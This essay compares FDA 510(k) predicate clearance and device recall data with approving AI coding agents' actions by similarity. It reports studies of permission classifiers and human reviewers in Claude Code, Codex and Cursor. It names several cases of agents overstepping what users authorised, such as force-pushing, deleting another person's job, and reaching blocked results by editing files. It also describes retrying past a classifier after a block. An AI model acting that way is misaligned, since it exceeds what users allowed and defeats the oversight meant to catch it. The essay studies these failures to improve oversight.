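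Creep can also come from combining devices. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced a surgical robot, the Da Vinci Si, to a network of 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including operating tables, retractors and surgical sponges. Comparing 50 devices in technical detail takes a long time and needs data that are often missing, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest a simpler warning sign, which is a change in product category between a device and its predicate. A company could similarly flag any request from an agent that resembles earlier approved ones but uses a tool none of them used.

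Devices also improve through gradual change, so a long chain of comparisons doesn't prove that a device is dangerous. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think laboratory testing handles small changes effectively in most cases, but they worry that the published evidence may be too limited once many changes have accumulated.

The applicant also chooses the predicate, and can pick one that makes bad results irrelevant. Hines and colleagues describe the Menaflex, an implant that replaces damaged cartilage in the knee. Its maker, ReGen, ran a two-year randomised trial in which the implant showed no benefit on any of the three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied for clearance by arguing that the Menaflex was a surgical mesh, like those used for hernias. An FDA reviewer pointed out that none of those meshes goes into a weight-bearing joint. The company told an advisory committee to judge "the function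 of this device as a surgical mesh" rather than the clinical outcome. The FDA refused two applications and cleared the third in December 2008. It later criticised its own handling of the case, including its response to pressure from the company and members of Congress.

### Devices with recalled predicates

Cases like these could be a handful among tens of thousands, so several teams have counted recalls. The FDA uses "recall" for both withdrawing a product and correcting it, for example with a new label. The agency grades recalls by the harm they are meant to prevent. Class I recalls, the most serious, involve a reasonable probability of serious injury or death, and class II recalls generally involve temporary or reversible harm.

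Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined the 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127, and 56 of those (44%) had a predicate that also had a class I recall. This share is hard to interpret alone because it excludes devices that were never recalled.

Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Kadakia and colleagues compared devices based on recalled predicates with devices based on similar predicates that had no such recall. The first group had 6.4 times the risk of a class I recall. The 95% confidence interval is 3.6 to 11.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

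The absolute risk is still fairly low. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 0.8% of the devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017 had a class I recall by the end of 2019. If the comparison group had about the same risk, about 5% of devices with a recalled predicate would have a class I recall in a similar period.

Everhart and colleagues published a larger study in the same issue of JAMA. It covered 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, of which 4,007 (11.4%) had a class I or class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a recall than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). The risk also rose with the number of predicates cited, which is consistent with the hip case.

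The risk of recall fell as the newest predicate got older, by 0.8 percentage points for a typical (one standard deviation) difference in age. An older predicate has had more time to reveal its faults, so this modestly supports the idea behind proven in use. It also suggests a weakness in the 510(k) test, which doesn't require predicates to have a minimum service record. But older predicates may be more common among products that hardly change, such as simple instruments, and those may be safer anyway.

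Only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the whole difference in risk, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices, so banning them would prevent less than 1% of recalls.

MedTech Dive reported that Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards against problematic predicates, while Everhart and colleagues thought regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules. In Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), Everhart's co-author Pinar Karaca-Mandic defends the pathway as a source of innovation and competition, but says certain kinds of submission need more guidance.

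### Other explanations for the link

A comment published in May 2023 pointed out that Everhart's team had identified predicates with an algorithm that extracts device numbers from the FDA's public documents. This method can miss a predicate or pick up a device mentioned for some other reason. Random errors make a real link look weaker than it is. But the errors could exaggerate the link if the documents for complicated devices, which may be riskier, also contain more device numbers.

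Missing documents are harder to fix than extraction errors, which are probably not the main weakness. Zargar and Carr reached a dead end 128 times in their mesh network, 106 of them because the FDA's website had no summary for the device. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, consider pattern matching effective for extracting predicate numbers, though distinguishing a main predicate from a secondary one takes some interpretation. Their system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to read the documents, agreed with human readers about the main predicate at least 98% of the time.

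The type of device matters more. Suppose one device in ten is of a risky type, such as a ventilator, with a 5% chance of a class I recall, while the others have a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that new devices cite predicates of their own type and that a predicate's recall has no effect on its successors. Devices with recalled predicates would still have about three times the recall rate of the rest, because more of them are of the risky type.

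Real differences between device types are even larger. Dubin and colleagues found that 3.4% of anaesthesia devices had a class I recall, compared with 0.1% of orthopaedic devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found wide variation within a single specialty. In that study, 4.1% of lasers and similar equipment had any recall, compared with 14.6% of implants and fixation devices, though only 41 devices were in the second group. Kadakia and colleagues matched their predicates, which should remove part of this effect, but how much depends on how finely the matching separates device types.

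Manufacturers also differ in how carefully they make devices and how readily they recall them. Companies often cite their own earlier products as predicates, as the maker of the Da Vinci robot did, so careless production or a readiness to recall can lead to recalls of both devices even if the new one inherited no design flaw.

Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised a different objection in an interview with Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*. He said a manufacturer may have fixed the fault before anyone used the device as a predicate, or the fault may have come from a later change that the new device never copied. Henry still advised manufacturers to keep watching their predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, for as long as they remain on sale. That would be sensible even if the two designs shared no flaw, because a recall of similar equipment is a useful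 warning.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dhawan and colleagues give the example of two laser units recalled because a label lacked a "danger" symbol. They also point out that the ASR hip had only a class II recall, although it arguably harmed public health more than many devices with class I recalls. So a study restricted to class I recalls, like that of Kadakia and colleagues, would exclude the ASR hip, the best-known failure of approval by comparison.

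### Recalls after fuller review

High recall rates among devices cleared by comparison would be weaker evidence against comparison if devices approved on direct evidence were recalled as often. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, August 2026) covers 193 high-risk devices that received full premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. By July 2025, 35% had had a serious recall and 10% had had a class I recall, according to the summary in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). These rates are far higher than those for 510(k) devices.

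| Study | Devices | Route | Any recall counted | Class I recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and colleagues | 28,246 (2008–2017) | 510(k) | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Dubin and colleagues | 310 (2008–2017) | Full approval | 27.1% | 5.2% |
| Everhart and colleagues | 35,176 (2003–2018) | 510(k) | 11.4% | Not separated |
| Dhawan and colleagues | 48,376 (2008–2023) | 510(k) | 11.1% | Not available for all |
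| Mooghali and colleagues | 193 (2014–2023) | Full approval | 35.2% | 10.4% |

When Dubin and colleagues also adjusted for how long each device had been on sale, fully approved devices had 2.7 times the first-recall rate of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the class I recall rate. Earlier researchers had reported the opposite, that 510(k) devices were between two and nearly twelve times as likely to have a recall. Many of the earlier studies started from lists of recalls. About 97% of recalled devices come from the 510(k) pathway, but so do 99% of all the devices in the Dubin study. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* reports an early correction for this, which put the class I recall rate for 510(k) devices at 80 out of 16,522, or 0.48%.

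The FDA requires full approval for the riskiest devices and watches them more closely afterwards, so these findings don't show that clinical studies make devices less safe. Nearly three quarters of the devices that Mooghali and colleagues studied were implants, and almost a third supported or sustained life. Of the life-supporting devices, 23% had a class I recall, compared with less than 5% of the others. A fair test would compare devices of the same type and risk that took different routes to market, and none of these studies does so.

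The data do show how much full approval can miss. The main clinical studies followed patients for a median of six to nine months, but the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Manufacturers attributed most recalls to causes present before the device reached the market, such as its design. Study quality seemed to matter. A third of the devices approved on the basis of a study with no control group had a class I recall, compared with 6% of those tested against a concurrent control group. But most other features that Mooghali and colleagues examined did not predict recalls, and they concluded that regulators need much better monitoring after approval.

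Full approval also takes much longer. Hines and colleagues report that reviews in 2006 took an average of 283 days for full approval and 54 days for 510(k). In the period Dubin and colleagues studied, the FDA cleared about 2,800 devices a year through 510(k) and fully approved 31. Requiring full approval for every device would delay thousands of products and require clinical trials for them, though most are never recalled. A lawyer writing for the FDA Law Blog argues that the comparative test is well suited to the broad range of moderate-risk devices. The recall rates are consistent with that argument, but less so for implants like the ASR XL, which Congress had meant to go through full approval.

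### AI-enabled devices

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,247 medical devices that use AI, more than 90% of them through 510(k), according to Li and colleagues. Many analyse scans or test results.

Software can end up far from the device that began its chain of comparisons, because very different programs can fit the same general description. In 2008 the FDA cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which compares gene activity in a tumour with that of 15 common tumour types to suggest where the cancer began. Hines and colleagues found that its predicate was a 2005 program for helping to diagnose autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. All three use a computer to compare a sample with a stored database, but that resemblance is almost no evidence that the Pathwork test identifies cancers correctly. Similarly, two AI agents that both "read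 a request and choose a tool" may have little else in common.

Public evidence from patients is limited. Li and colleagues used a language model to analyze the FDA's summaries and found clinical testing of some kind in 54%, though the model's results on that point matched those of human readers only 81% of the time. Testing that followed patients forward in time stayed at around 10% of summaries throughout the period, while testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%.

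*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with recall records from late 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

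Many of the devices were new and could only have had early recalls, so the raw count could exaggerate how early recalls come. Lee and colleagues also made an estimate that allows for this, in which about 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Around two fifths of the five-year risk therefore still falls in the first year. That is a reason to monitor an AI system most closely just after its release, when it has had little time to build up a clean record.

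Lee and colleagues also found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for manufacturer type, clearance year and medical specialty. The maker seemed to matter even more, since publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, but larger companies may also sell more units and hear about more faults.

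*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is less conclusive about clinical validation. Of the 903 devices studied, 43 were recalled. The rate was 7.8% for devices with no clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other features, the paper estimates that a typical device's one-year recall risk is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the margins of error overlap almost completely. Part of the gap may have disappeared because the analysis also adjusted for safety reports received after release. A poorly tested device may produce more of these reports before it is recalled, so adjusting for them can hide some of the harm from poor testing.

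Hardware made a clearer difference, with a 12.1% recall rate for software sold as part of a physical device and 2.1% for software sold alone. Broken parts may explain some of the gap, and so may companies' ability to fix software without announcing a recall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their study left out such updates. An AI agent that runs on a developer's servers is even easier to change without public notice, so counts of public recalls would probably miss most of its faults.

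The most common problem reported for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, was that people had not used the software as the manufacturer expected. Comparing two programs can't reveal such problems, because they depend on how the software is used (its operational profile).

### Reforms since 2011

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process and recommended phasing it out, concluding that substantial equivalence to a predicate was not enough to show that a device is safe and effective. The recommendation stalled. According to the trade publication BioWorld, the institute offered no alternative and considered the idea of a predicate nearly indispensable to any replacement. The FDA cannot abolish the process because Congress created it, and 510(k) is still the main route to the US market in 2026.

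Smaller legal changes have been slow as well. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to decide by December 1996 which types of high-risk device on the market since before 1976 should need full approval. Hines and colleagues found that the agency had dealt with only 38% of those types by the deadline. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, 19 types of high-risk device, including metal-on-metal hips, could still use 510(k) at the end of 2012.

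FDA guidance discouraged split predicates in 2014, according to the trade fair organiser Medtec China. In 2023 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers prefer a predicate that was cleared on the basis of well-established test methods, performs at least as well as expected, has no unresolved safety problems in its design or use, and has had no design-related recall. These recommendations address the patterns that Kadakia's and Everhart's teams found. But the FDA told manufacturers in a webinar that the guidance would not change the legal standard even when final, so a company can still cite a predicate that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

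There is little evidence that these measures have reduced recalls. The large 510(k) studies all found recall rates close to 11%, but they cover overlapping years and could not have shown a moderate improvement. From 2020 to 2024, manufacturers began between 736 and 865 recalls a year across all types of device, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). The FDA's follow-up is also weak. In December 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit office, called for changes to the agency's oversight of recalls (*Medical Device Recalls*, 2025). The clearest effect of any measure is the withdrawal of vaginal mesh after the 2012 orders, in which the FDA asked for direct evidence but left the comparison test unchanged.

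Europe is moving in the opposite direction. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* warns that the EU's proposed changes would let makers of high-risk implants rely more on data from similar devices, so some new implants could reach patients with no clinical evidence of their own.

The reform most relevant to AI is the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve future updates in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve, and how it will handle the risks. It then needs no new submission for updates that stay within the plan. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in 2024. US law also limits predicate creep, because a later applicant can use as a predicate only the version the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under the plan.

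Under such a plan, an update must pass tests chosen before anyone knew the results, whereas an ordinary equivalence claim lets the manufacturer argue afterwards that the differences don't matter. A shop could do the same for its refund agent by deciding in advance that any new model must refuse a fixed set of fraudulent requests before it handles real ones. The plan still depends on choosing the right tests, and it may not cover a change in how customers behave. The recall data that Lee's and Ren's teams used end in 2024, the year of the final guidance, so they cannot show whether devices with change plans have fewer recalls.

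## How people and classifiers judge what an agent asks to do

An FDA reviewer has weeks to decide whether a new device is close enough to an old one. A programmer supervising a coding agent makes a similar decision dozens of times a day, often in a few seconds, and most of the agent's requests look like earlier ones that turned out fine. Several companies now let a second AI model make the decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

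### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage.

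The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. If both had reviewed every command and either could veto it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain that decline, but it doesn't explain why about five out of six testers approved the command near the start. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the command's timing was random. If quick, careless testers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

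Anthropic commissioned the study, makes both the agent and the classifier, and published the result while announcing the new default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than programmers usually are, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from the study for the testers or the classifier, and a tester who rejected every command would have scored 100%. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which should suit a classifier with a list of dangers to look for. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how much programmers catch in their own work. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is so wide that these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse it for commands of this kind.

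In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people did much better. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven and took roughly eight seconds per decision.

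The two experiments differ in almost every way, but two differences could help designers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a coding agent's prompt usually shows a command. Unwanted actions were also common in Yan's study, so participants had a reason to keep checking. Some of the approvals were deliberate. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

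For a third group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first. It referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Referring suspicious actions to a person therefore protects the user only when that person rejects the unwanted ones.

### What approval rates show

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the figure is weak evidence by itself because most prompts concern safe, routine commands, nearly all of which a careful reviewer would approve. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which cannot get tired, approves around 99% of the requests it receives, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human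 oversight*.

Users reject Claude Code's plans much more often, 39% of the time. This shows that the same people can be critical, but not that they are better at spotting danger in plans, since they may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different design. Still, a plan shows how the steps fit together, which separate prompts don't, so a reviewer can more easily notice a combination such as an email change followed by a refund.

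Many users avoid prompts by writing broad permission rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. Nearly half of users have rules that broad if these percentages are of all users, or about a quarter if they are only of users with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues likewise found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python".

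*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming files and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. For instance, the command "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation but runs whatever the script contains.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

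These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. They can't be read as rates for all sessions, because the monitoring may flag one mode more readily than the other. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, which would reverse the ranking.

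Users also choose when to approve by hand. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's own collection of customer stories, an engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks every call himself or herself when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when Claude Code reviews colleagues' work for him. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse than auto mode sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good. One advantage of the comparison over the tester study is that the projects and the damage were real.

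### Does familiarity wear reviewers down?

Reviews of finished code provide a longer record than permission prompts. A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is added to a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Requests for changes fell by about half, and reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

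Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience with agents predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence that steady improvement in the agents doesn't fully explain the rise in approvals. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. However, nobody measured the quality of the agents' code, and reviewers with more experience may have correctly learned which kinds of agent work need less attention. The data are therefore consistent with either habituation alone or a mixture of habituation and justified trust.

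In a follow-up on the same data, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found no steady decline in the comments' vocabulary, technical detail or practical suggestions as approvals rose, though the researchers had expected the comments to become vaguer. The average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but of much the same kind, so a manager who sampled them to check review quality would probably not have noticed a change.

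A laboratory study in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests why experience can mislead. In the study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, in some cases after running checks that could not have revealed the problem. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one recalled, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

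That user was reasoning from a clean record, as a supplier does in a proven-in-use argument, but the record came partly from the user's own checking. Once the user stops checking, silent failures are recorded as successes. How much a clean record can show depends on the share of failures noticed, and that share falls without anyone measuring it.

One response is to ask reviewers about fewer actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system that asks about five actions a day may be safer than one that asks about 500. This argument is based on modelling, not an experiment on people, but the decline in Anthropic's tester study is consistent with it. Choosing the right five actions then becomes critical, since the reviewer never sees the rest.

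### Consent to something similar

Classifiers don't get tired, but they sometimes allow actions the user never authorised, which is a central problem for approval by similarity. For its March 2026 analysis, Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The full classifier allowed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The collection is also predictably incomplete, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later.

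In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. The user might have written "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention force-pushing, a command that overwrites a project's shared history. Or the user might have approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic calls such material "approval-shaped evidence". The earlier consent was real, but the classifier failed to check whether it covered the new action's consequences.

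More reasoning did not fix this error. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons about only the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic tried to correct the error by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that improved results overall.

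The comparison can also go wrong before any approval, when the agent decides what the user meant. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. The agent judged similarity by name, when it needed to consider who owned the job.

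A push uploads code to another copy of the project. Pushing a company's code to the team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may expose secrets. Anthropic has since given the classifier information about whether the destination is public, private or trusted, a correction the refund desk also needs.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect instead of its surface text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to examine what the script does. Auto mode also sets aside permission rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, including those for package managers' "run" commands, so a rule that allows every "npm run test" is no longer enough to approve the command.

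When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. Most of the time this is helpful, and it means false alarms cause little disruption. But it also gives an overeager agent several attempts at getting past an imperfect check. If each overreaching action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that made three attempts would succeed at least once about 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

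### How other companies review actions

OpenAI's Codex depends more heavily on its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues present an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 needed to leave it, and a separate reviewing agent approved 713 of them. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach.

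OpenAI measured the system's convenience by how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had approved. That is a sensible measure of how often the system interrupts users, but it would be a poor measure of the reviewer's judgement, because a reviewer could match users who approve requests out of habit simply by approving everything.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much the reviewer should see. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and in its tests the classifier caught overreach better without the extra material. However, the classifier can't determine whether a job number came from a genuine search or from the agent's guess. Codex's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages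 and the results of relevant commands, and can make read-only checks itself, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

OpenAI also defines consent unusually narrowly. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry in the same context. This approval does not extend to similar actions later, whereas approval through a "don't ask again" button does.

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the coding tool runs known-safe calls immediately, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and has a classifier review the rest. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The company ran the same cases repeatedly to find decisions that changed, then tightened the classifier until it was more consistent. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user objected that ticking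 a box beside a single command had switched their general setting to automatic review. The reply conceded that this wasn't clear enough about consent, but said risky commands would still go through other checks.

Google's Chrome browser uses a separate model to check whether each step its agent proposes serves the user's goal. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this model sees only a summary of the action, not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Chrome's agent is also designed to ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message, however ordinary the request looks. In Jules, Google's coding agent, a second agent criticises plans that no person will review. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that this reduced task failures by 9.5%, a figure that measures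 how well the agent does its work rather than how much harm is avoided.

Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Chrome's list of sensitive steps follows the same principle. Both sort requests by their possible consequences, so a purchase goes to a person even if the user has approved many similar ones.

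### Predicting what the user would approve

Another way to reduce prompts is to learn from each user's earlier answers. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's decisions about sharing data were fairly consistent within one area of life and carried over to others. It therefore tries to predict a new decision from the person's history, the type of data and the tool requesting it, along with the decisions of people with similar habits. For personal preferences, such as whether an assistant may use someone's location, this could spare users many prompts that they would always answer the same way.

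However, a program that predicts approvals accurately doesn't necessarily make safe decisions. If users approve 97% of requests, a program that always predicts "yes" is right 97% of the time but never stops anything. A program trained on the testers' decisions in Anthropic's study would have learned to approve dangerous commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since users may approve out of fatigue, and recommend keeping what an agent is allowed to do separate from what the user intended.

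In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on each action individually. The rule-setters chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the prompts appeared. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted.

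The comparison isn't clean, because Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment had ended. The "never" rules stopped all 31 unwanted actions they covered, but few participants were willing to write them, so the comparison also doesn't show that firm rules fail.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Independent tests have found that classifiers perform far worse than their makers report. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files without a clear statement of which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to project files without review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The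 classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, though chance could explain the difference.

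Most of these errors came from missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit the agent crossed appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the test's answer key might restrict a clean-up to the user's own files when the request never mentioned ownership. A careful human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess. People don't always agree on such cases, either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers about which of 125 agent actions were risky, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

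Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
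| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which adjusting a classifier's strictness can't normally achieve. Stronger models did not have this effect. With the original requests, a stronger model in Codex missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual model missed 77. A stronger model in Claude Code missed almost none, but only because it refused to give a verdict at the second stage, which the product treats as a block.

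Stating the limits also helped the agents. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents with vague instructions tend to guess, and overstep at least one limit in more than half of runs. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each agent with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

This supports Graydon's view that someone who knows the right conditions does not need the analogy. But a reviewer also needs the facts to apply those conditions. In a version of the test that used one checking procedure with several models, stating the limits alone did not reduce the misses on cancelled jobs, because the command contained only a job number. The models missed 60% of those cases with the limits alone, and 4% when they could also read the earlier results showing who owned each job.

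A checker can also recognise that an action crosses a limit the user set and approve it anyway. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. That policy may be reasonable for a scratch file, but the user had ruled those actions out.

The stated limits in this experiment came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves, and the shop's staff might not have thought to restrict refunds to the card used for the purchase until a customer typed in an account number.

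## Whether agents behave alike in similar cases

Stating the limits helps a reviewer judge whether a new request resembles an approved one. But an equivalence claim holds only if the agent also acts in the new case as it did in the old one. A language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, or when someone rewords it. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often this happens.

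### One easy question in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A variant might change a name, the clause order or a detail of the picture, but it requires the same skill. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

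The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four versions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure. Each could solve at least one version in every family, so they seldom lacked the basic skill.

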